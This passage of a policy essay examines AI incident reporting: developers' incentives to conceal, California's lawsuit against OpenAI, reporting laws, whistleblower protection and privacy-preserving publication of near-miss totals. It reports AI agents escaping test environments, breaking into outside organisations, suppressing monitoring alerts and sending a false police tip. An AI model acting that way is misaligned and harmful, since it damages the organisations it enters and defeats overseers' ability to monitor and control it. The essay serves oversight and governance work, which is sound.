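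A frontier developer may have little incentive to report an incident. Its report may reach plaintiffs and rivals, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. An unreported incident may also go undiscovered, since some of the organisations that AI models broke into this summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The penalty for being caught is uncertain too. The main American hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself.

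Developers disclosed a good deal in 2026, though these assumptions imply they should have disclosed almost nothing. Some of that disclosure was forced, since Hugging Face had already spoken publicly. The assumptions also leave out managers who think disclosure is right, and employees who would talk if their company didn't.

It also treats each incident separately, which understates the danger of keeping many secrets. Suppose a company conceals ten incidents, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery. The chance that at least one comes out is about 65 per cent. If finding one leads investigators to the other nine, the company loses 195 on average by staying silent (65 per cent of 300), compared with 50 by reporting all ten. A developer with many incidents therefore has more reason to be open than a developer with one, provided someone would investigate properly after the first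 discovery.

### What California's lawsuit does to the sums

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state calls risky.

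Some of the evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes from the company itself. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

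But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

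In the model's terms, the lawsuit raises the cost of both reporting and concealment, and it is hard to say which will matter more to a rival's lawyers. The lawsuit is weak evidence that volunteering information gets a company sued, because the attack at its centre would have become public whatever OpenAI did, and the admission about 80 losses of control came during an official inquiry. Still, a developer with an undisclosed near miss will notice how easily a published account can be used in a complaint.

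### Arguments about safe harbours

GovAI recommends that lawmakers pilot safe harbours because the promise of leniency should produce earlier and franker reports. It also recommends requiring developers to report near misses, preserve specified data, accept independent investigations of serious events, and show that they have fixed what went wrong. The combination makes sense in the model, because the safe harbour reduces the penalties for reporting while preserved data and outside investigators make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered. A safe harbour on its own would give up the penalties without making it harder for the company to hide incidents.

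Kolt and colleagues proposed a narrower protection in 2024, against legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. A company that reported a break-in would not be worse off for reporting it, but it could still be held liable for the break-in itself. They also suggested that developers pay a bond before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The bond would give a company something to lose even when no single incident was likely to come to light, but someone would have to be able to tell whether the company was reporting in good faith or selectively withholding incidents.

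Critics object that immunity rewards negligence, because a developer could save money on its sandbox, report the model's escape and pay nothing. In its assessment of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

A safe harbour sacrifices more deterrence when the regulator was likely to find out anyway. If a company cares only about average losses, a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 20 deters it about as much as a certain fine of 2. A regulator that waives the fine in return for a report gives up a deterrent worth 2 and gains a report that would otherwise not exist. If the chance of discovery is 90 per cent, the regulator gives up a deterrent worth 18 for a report it hardly needed. Safe harbours are therefore worth offering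 for near misses that nobody outside the company could see, but not for public disasters.

A safe harbour should protect the report but not the underlying facts, as the patient safety law does. Otherwise, companies could hide evidence by putting every embarrassing document into a protected report.

Exclusions can deal with much of the remaining worry. Deliberate violations and false reports are easy to exclude. Recklessness is harder to exclude, because a company may not file if it fears a later argument over whether it was reckless. A more precise rule would be safer. For example, a developer could lose protection if it had already reported the same fault and had not repaired it within 90 days. Alder would then know before filing whether the unchanged password disqualified it.

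A developer should have to file within a fixed period after discovering an event. Otherwise, it could wait to report the event until a journalist asked about it. The scheme itself should lapse after perhaps two years unless lawmakers renew it, since nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond to it.

The strongest reason not to extend a safe harbour to civil lawsuits is still that victims could lose compensation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, conditional immunity and no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without requiring them to prove who was to blame. If lawmakers did limit lawsuits, a compensation fund paid for by developers would at least spare victims the cost of incidents that the industry learns from.

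A sensible pilot program would probably start with near misses, bar regulators from using the reports in enforcement, reduce fines for companies that file on time, and leave victims' rights as they are. Lawsuits are a smaller concern with near misses because they have few victims or none. The main legal risk is that a later victim will cite the report to prove that the company had been warned, and a privilege would address that risk better than an immunity.

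### What developers already have to report

Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped and broken into something. Three states and the European Union have their own rules.

| Law | Event that triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
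| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |

The deadlines apply to few events, so they are less strict than they look. Arnold and Llerena explain that all three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased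 catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions before OpenAI published its technical report. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the exam to test hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply. The last condition was the hardest to satisfy, since the attack cost little money and hurt nobody, which falls far short of a catastrophe. A company often can't tell whether a model was deceiving it until it has investigated, yet these laws don't require a report until that question is answered.

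California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The law also did not cover the hijacked German website or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI's leaders have since called for the law to be strengthened.

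Even a report that met the threshold might give the state little information. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Breaking California's law carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*), a small sum for a frontier developer. In the model, the fine hardly changes how much a developer loses if it is caught.

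### The European inquiry

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also based on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

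A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The count starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission's AI Office, which found the information insufficient. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the break-ins and of any effect on organisations based in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies, though some accounts describe this as an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο»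 OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual sales.

It is uncertain whether the Act applied to the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* think this exemption covers the incidents, though it doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer's duties would begin when its sandbox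 failed, and the developer might not discover the failure for weeks.

Whatever a court decides, the Commission can compel answers, which a voluntary channel can't. It can also fine a provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

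### How long victims waited

Most of these duties run to governments. The organisations that the agents actually entered have often had to wait.

OpenAI told Australia's government about a breach of the country's Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened, according to the TechRadar opinion piece. Fischer and Presta write that the company had known for about a month by then, and that it emailed its warning to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

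Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google's own delay in telling the public was nearly two months, and that it disclosed the break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. CNA reports that in some other cases, independent researchers found a breakout before the developer disclosed it.

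Delay destroys evidence because organisations typically keep their access logs for only 90 days, according to the TechRadar piece. An Australian investigator with such logs would have had six days to save the earliest entries. By the time Google confirmed the May breaches, the logs would have been gone. If a victim can't reconstruct an intrusion, it can't be sure that the intruder left nothing behind.

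Companies can reasonably reply that early accounts are often wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set as though the company had already found the root cause. But a victim can change its passwords and preserve its logs without knowing the root cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the event is over, which would answer the Forum's concern. The first notice to a victim could be three sentences long and should be due within a day or two of discovery. No safe harbour should excuse a developer from sending it.

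If the duty to report starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can postpone it by not looking. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments, which companies have a reason to skimp on if the results create a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard. Lawmakers could require developers to review logs at fixed intervals.

### Keeping a voluntary channel separate

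Reporting schemes in other fields often combine compulsory reports of serious events with voluntary reports of lesser ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended the same combination for AI two years before the current incidents. The practical difficulty is keeping each part from damaging the other.

A voluntary report must not count as a mandatory one, or companies would send everything to the friendlier recipient. It also should not create a legal duty that the event itself did not, which the Forum fears could happen. A statute could prevent both by providing that a voluntary report is not an admission that an event met the legal threshold, and that filing one neither starts nor stops the deadline for a mandatory report. That deadline would depend only on what the developer knew about the event.

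Suppose Alder's monitors catch an agent leaving its sandbox on a Monday. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so Alder files a near-miss report with the custodian. On Thursday it discovers that the agent had altered a hospital's schedule and that a patient was injured as a result. This is probably a critical safety incident. Alder has 15 days from Thursday to tell California and, once the new laws take effect, 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. It must warn the hospital at once. It sends the states the facts but not its frank analysis, which stays with the custodian.

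If the custodian's analyst had spotted the connection first, she should have told Alder that the event looked reportable and recorded that she had done so. She should not have told the state herself, except to prevent an imminent danger to life. After her call, Alder could no longer claim ignorance, which is fair given the help it received. Rival developers that received a de-identified warning would not have to report anything to the states, because the duty concerns a developer's own models.

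GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reports mandatory would leave less room for a voluntary channel, but the two could be combined. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report many events periodically, and anonymise and combine them. The government could therefore require developers to send it a short quarterly list of near misses, with dates and types, and let them send full narratives to the custodian voluntarily. The list would make concealment riskier, because a later check of the logs could reveal an omission. The narratives would remain candid because they would be voluntary.

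Even a well-designed pair of channels will fail if filing takes too much work. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law gives some companies and other parties a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. A developer could enter the facts once, in a form that sends the required parts to each state and includes a separate section that only the custodian could open.

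### The dismissals at OpenAI

These protections all cover companies, but the person who first sees an agent misbehave is usually an employee, who can lose their job for telling the wrong people.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak reported being told, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

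Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

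OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It did not say what the further breach was. The company said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. It agreed with the letter that developers must preserve the ability to monitor their models. It added in its full statement, carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

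Outsiders can't settle which account is right. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks most outside commentators believe the researchers, but accepts that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal. The effect on reporting is much the same either way, because an engineer who doesn't know what was forbidden will also avoid things that were allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and any confidential scheme would need similar written rules before it received its first report.

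### What whistleblower law covers

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about a violation of the Act or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports.

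The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary software engineer who came across the message board might not qualify. The danger must also be specific and substantial, and "catastrophic" means roughly what it does in the reporting rules, with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. In May, an employee could hardly have been confident that a strange message board met that standard. Protected reports can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to METR or a private custodian.

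Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. That helps with suspected violations, but near misses often don't break any rules.

Lawmakers could close most of the gap by adding an approved custodian to the list of protected recipients and covering any employee who reports an incident or near miss in good faith. Developers would want limits, and some are reasonable. An employee should not be free to send the custodian a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), or to give a journalist the same material they reported and claim the protection that covers reports to the custodian.

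An employer can always give another reason for a dismissal, so the burden of proof matters as much as the list. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. An employee who reported in confidence would first have to prove that the report existed, and the custodian could not confirm it without breaking its promise of confidentiality. A dated receipt, like the strip NASA returns to pilots, would let the employee prove that the report existed and decide when to reveal it.

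## How can totals be published without revealing which firm reported?

A custodian that keeps every file secure can still expose a reporter through what it publishes. Even a total, such as the number of near misses reported in six months, may let each developer work out a good deal about the others if there are only six of them. This problem doesn't arise with thousands of pilots, because their total reveals nothing about any one of them.

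Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier, and five rivals report their near misses from January to June. Alder reports 40, Birch 9, Cedar 6, Dogwood 3, and Elm and Fir one each. The custodian publishes the total, 60, without any names.

### What each firm can work out

Every firm knows its own count and can subtract it from the total.

| Firm | Own reports | Reports from the other five |
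|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 20 |
| Birch | 9 | 51 |
| Cedar | 6 | 54 |
| Dogwood | 3 | 57 |
| Elm | 1 | 59 |
| Fir | 1 | 59 |

Birch now knows that Alder reported at most 51 near misses, which is 27.5 per cent above the true figure. It also knows that at least one of its five rivals reported 11 or more, because five firms reporting 10 each would total only 50. Alder learns that it reported twice as many as all its competitors combined, which may tempt its managers to report fewer next time.

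Outside knowledge makes these estimates more precise. If Cedar tells Birch its count, the two can lower their upper estimate for Alder to 45. A security consultant who works for both could make the same calculation without any collusion between them. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for official statisticians, gives the extreme case of 100 companies, 99 of which must publish their figures anyway, so anybody can subtract those from the total to find the hundredth. Likewise, if five of six developers published their own counts, anybody could calculate the sixth developer's count.

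### Rules from official statistics

Statistical offices have long had this problem, because a region may have one large mine and several tiny ones, and the region's mining turnover is then roughly the large mine's turnover. They have developed tests to run before publishing a figure, and a standard European reference on the subject is by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*. Three of the tests are common:

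- **The minimum-contributor rule** makes a total unsafe if too few firms contribute to it. The usual minimum is three, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure and find the other's exactly.
- **The dominance rule** makes a total unsafe if the largest firm, or the largest few together, account for more than a set share of it. Alder accounts for 67 per cent of the 60 reports, and Alder and Birch together for 82 per cent.
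- **The p% rule** makes a total unsafe if what remains after removing the two largest counts is less than p per cent of the largest count.

If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest counts, the p% rule makes the total unsafe when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁.

In the example, 60 − 40 − 9 = 11. If the custodian sets p at 10, the limit is 4 and the total is safe to publish. If it sets p at 30, the limit is 12 and the total is unsafe.

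The formula removes the two largest counts because the second-largest firm can best estimate the largest firm's count. Birch's estimate of 51 is too high by the 11 reports that the other four firms filed. Setting p at 30 requires that estimate to be at least 30 per cent too high, but it is only 27.5 per cent too high.

SDCTools recommends the p% rule over a dominance rule. Suppose a total of 100,000 includes 50,000 from one firm and 49,000 from another. The total passes a dominance rule set at 90 per cent, because no firm contributed more than that share. But the second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first firm's at 51,000, which is only 2 per cent too high.

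The custodian should not reveal the value of p. If Birch knew that the total had passed the test with p set to 10, it could work out that Alder reported no more than 46, because a higher count would have made the total fail.

*Producing Safe Tables* explains that statisticians don't apply dominance and p% rules to simple counts of people, because each person counts as one. Near-miss totals are different because each firm contributes a different number, just as each mine has a different turnover. But while everybody in mining knows which mine is the largest and only its turnover is secret, developers may not know which of them reports the most. Alder probably wants to hide that more than anything else. The rules assume that rivals already know which firm it is. This is a sensible precaution, since rivals can guess from press coverage and from who runs the most agents, but the rules can't stop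 them guessing.

### How tables leak when readers compare them

A bare total isn't much use to anyone trying to prevent accidents, so the custodian will want to publish the types of near miss too. Its private records might look like this:

| Type of near miss | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm | Fir | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left its test environment | 22 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
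| Agent used a password without permission | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Agent interfered with monitoring | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All types | 40 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

All five cases of interference with monitoring came from Alder, so the custodian hides that number in the published table. But a reader who sees the total of 60 and the other two counts, 34 and 21, can recover it by subtraction, so the custodian has to hide a second number too. If it hides the password count, readers can tell only that the two hidden numbers add up to 26. For larger tables, statisticians use software to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each hidden number, and hide more numbers until those ranges are wide enough.

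The same subtraction works on tables published at different times. Suppose Alder leaves the scheme in August and withdraws its reports, and the custodian reissues the January to June total as 20 instead of 60. Anyone who kept the old table now knows that Alder reported 40. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) shows that a second total without one participant reveals that participant's figure completely if nobody else's has changed. A weekly running total can also expose a firm. If it rises from 60 to 63 in the week when Birch has a well-publicised outage, readers will conclude that the new reports came from Birch.

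The custodian should therefore publish on fixed dates, for periods that do not overlap, and should check the difference between two tables as carefully as the tables themselves. It can't always prevent that difference from being revealing. If a seventh developer joins and the total rises from 60 to 75, the increase will suggest that the newcomer reported about 15 incidents.

Publishing ranges helps with this. If the custodian reports between 50 and 74 near misses, Birch can conclude only that Alder reported at most 65, which is 62.5 per cent above the true figure. An upper limit of 61 would be enough to satisfy the p% rule with p at 30. The custodian must fix its ranges in advance, because readers could guess the true total if the range were always centred on that total.

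Delaying publication makes a total harder to connect with a particular outage and less useful to a competitor, though it doesn't change what can be calculated from the total. Totals that cover longer periods help if different firms have the most reports in different quarters. But if Alder files two thirds of the reports in every quarter, it will also file two thirds of the annual total.

### Differential privacy

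All these methods depend on guesses about what readers already know. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that traditional suppression offers no formal privacy guarantee and can reveal information about large contributors with certainty. Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee that holds whatever else a reader knows.

The custodian adds a random number, called noise, to the total before publishing it. It adds enough noise that removing one contribution would change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The custodian chooses ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more protection. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. A reader who thought there was an even chance that Alder had reported a certain event could be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the published number.

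In the simplest method, the noise follows a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, called the Laplace distribution. Its standard deviation, which is a measure of its typical size, is

√2 × (the most that one contribution can change the total) ÷ ε.

Everything then depends on whether "one contribution" means a report or a firm.

| What the noise hides at ε = 1 | Most it can change the total | Total before noise | Standard deviation of noise |
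|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 | 60 | 1.4 |
| A whole firm, with counts capped at 40 | 40 | 60 | 57 |
| A whole firm, with counts capped at 10 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

Hiding one report takes only a small change to the total. The custodian might publish 59 or 62, and nobody could tell whether any particular near miss was included. But Birch could still subtract its own 9 and estimate Alder's maximum almost as well as before.

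Hiding all of one firm's reports requires noise nearly as large as the total, so the published number of near misses would be negative about one time in nine. The custodian would also have to set the cap before seeing the reports, because a cap of 40 chosen to fit Alder would identify Alder.

A lower cap reduces the noise but distorts the total. With a cap of 10, the custodian counts only 10 of Alder's 40 reports, which lowers the total to 30 before adding any noise. The noise is still almost half the size of this reduced total. Official statisticians face the same choice when a single hospital or large shop provides most of the jobs in a rural area.

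More members would make the noise less of a problem. If 60 firms reported in the same pattern as these six, the capped total would be 300 and the noise would still be about 14, less than 5 per cent of that total. The cap would still exclude half of the true total of 600.

A weaker guarantee needs less noise. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) proposes one for businesses, based on the square roots of their figures. Suppose the custodian made two counts hard to tell apart whenever their square roots differed by no more than one. Alder's 40 reports would then be hard to tell apart from any number between about 28 and 54, and Elm's 1 from any number between 0 and 4. The noise would have to hide changes of about 13 reports in Alder's count rather than all 40, but rivals could still learn roughly how many Alder had filed.

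The protection also weakens with each publication, because the values of ε add up. Four quarterly totals at ε = 1 together guarantee only ε = 4 over the year, which allows a factor of about 55. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating the guarantees that sellers of this software offer. A developer should ask whether the guarantee covers its individual reports or the company as a whole. With six developers, protecting the whole company would make the total almost useless, so fixed ranges are the better choice.

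### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Differential privacy usually requires a central body that holds everyone's true figures, as *A glossary of differential privacy terms* notes. Developers that don't trust any such body could use secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result from their data without revealing the data.

Computing a total without revealing any one firm's count takes only simple arithmetic. Each firm can pick a random number, send it to a university, and send the custodian its near-miss count plus that number.

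| Firm | Near misses (kept secret) | Random number sent to the university | Masked count sent to the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 712 | 752 |
| Birch | 9 | 305 | 314 |
| Cedar | 6 | 961 | 967 |
| Dogwood | 3 | 148 | 151 |
| Elm | 1 | 530 | 531 |
| Fir | 1 | 877 | 878 |
| Sum | 60 | 3,533 | 3,593 |

The university tells the custodian only its sum, 3,533. The custodian subtracts that from 3,593 and gets the total, 60, without having seen any firm's count. (Real systems make the numbers wrap round, like hours on a clock, so that an unusually large masked count gives no hint of the real one.) The university and the custodian could recover every firm's count by comparing their lists line by line, so the method relies on their promise not to.

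Employers in Boston have used this method since 2015 to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Before that, no outside body had been willing to risk receiving the raw salary data, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues' *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. In 2017, 114 companies with 166,705 employees took part. The latest round covered 101 organisations and found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned in 2025, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a similar system for employers across the state, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

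The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has tried something closer to incident reporting. Its SCRAM project adds up companies' losses from cyberattacks while the data stay encrypted. Each company then uses its own key to help decrypt the result, and no other data are decrypted. The first study pooled 50 incidents from seven companies, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, though *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, gives the number of companies as six. Either way, the group was about as small as that of frontier developers. The study still produced useful results, showing that three kinds of security failure had each cost the companies more than $1 million in total.

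Secure computation hides each firm's input, but the result can still reveal information about it. If the custodian gets 60 this way, Birch can still subtract 9. The SCRAM results showed that every company had blocked unauthorised ports, a basic defence, so anyone who knew that a company had taken part also knew its answer. That finding was favourable, but a damaging one, such as "none of the six developers tests its monitors", would reveal each developer's answer in the same way.

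*Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants and that existing privacy methods were inadequate for such small groups. It proposed two alternatives. The first turns each number into yes-or-no questions and answers some of them at random. The second puts similar values into groups and publishes a summary of each group, which would be hard to do for Alder because no other firm's count is close to its 40.

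Research on the Boston method is more reassuring, but its assumptions fit salaries better than near misses. The designers recommended at least five contributors. Baccarini and colleagues later calculated that if there are five other honest participants besides the target, an attacker's uncertainty about the target's figure falls by less than 5 per cent. When Birch tries to work out Alder's count, there are only four others. The result is also an average for figures distributed like typical salaries, and a firm with two thirds of the total is not typical.

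Nobody can ask a follow-up question either. The SCRAM companies had all blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through those ports caused many of their costliest losses, and nobody could tell why from the totals. In a later study of 25 firms, Reynolds and colleagues could not inspect individual records or clean the data in the usual way, and accepted some imprecision to protect privacy. Lapets and colleagues warn that participants' data-entry mistakes are often impossible to correct. If Alder typed 4 instead of 40, by accident or on purpose, the custodian would publish a total of 24 without knowing it was wrong.

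A custodian that already receives full reports therefore gains little from counting them in this way. The method could be more useful for figures that the custodian needs but doesn't have to see, such as the number of agent runs. Readers need that number to interpret near-miss counts, but developers may want to hide how much testing they do.

### What competition law allows

Competition law is another reason to publish only blurred totals. Rivals that know each other's prices, costs or plans can raise prices or hold back products without an explicit agreement, so authorities are suspicious of such exchanges. A near-miss count is much less sensitive than a price, but a jump in Birch's count might mean that Birch has started testing a new model, and a rival could time its own release accordingly.

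Removing names isn't always enough to satisfy competition authorities. Agri Stats, which compiles data for American meat producers, was accused of issuing "loosely anonymized" reports that made it easier for producers to recognise their competitors. American Action Forum, a think tank, suggests a safety zone that sets a minimum number of firms, a maximum share for any one firm, or both. It also thinks sharing non-economic data is unlikely to raise competition concerns.

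The United States used to have a similar safety zone. The antitrust agencies created it in the 1990s for surveys of prices and wages in health care, and companies in other industries also used it as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to draw on at least five firms, with none accounting for more than 25 per cent of it, and no firm's data could be identifiable. An exchange of data outside the zone was not automatically illegal.

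Alder and its rivals would have met the five-firm minimum but failed the 25 per cent test, under which no firm could have filed more than 15 of the 60 reports. Six firms can pass that test only if their counts are fairly even.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the health-care safety zone in 2023 and their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They argued that the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions or advances in computing, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. The agencies now judge each case under general principles. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance, including on data sharing (National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026)).

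Sharing technical warnings carries less antitrust risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the agencies have suggested a properly structured exchange of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause concern. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cyber threat indicators, but only while the Act is in force.

Some AI companies want a much broader exemption, so that they can agree to limit the development of AI. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned whether they are sincere in also asking for more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already covers such cooperation or the agencies need to give clearer guidance. Publishing a total of near misses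 is far more modest than agreeing to delay a product, but a custodian should still keep the two apart, for instance by barring members from discussing release plans at meetings where they review the totals.

The European Union prohibits agreements and coordination that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide sales. One company revealing its plans to a rival may be enough to break the rule. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set no number of firms or age of data that makes every exchange safe, but they treat exchanges as less risky when the data are old and hard to trace to a particular company. With only six firms, it is difficult to stop readers from working out which one the data came from. Developers can't assume they will get special treatment either, since the EU's top competition official has argued that competition between AI companies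 itself reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

In both places, the safest arrangement is for each developer to report only to the custodian, and for the custodian to publish the same delayed ranges to everyone. Members would then learn only what customers and regulators could also read.

### The summaries that AI laws require

California will soon have to solve this problem. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must also publish a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, as the law firm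 Fisher Phillips explains. The law doesn't set a minimum number of contributors or explain how to make the information anonymous.

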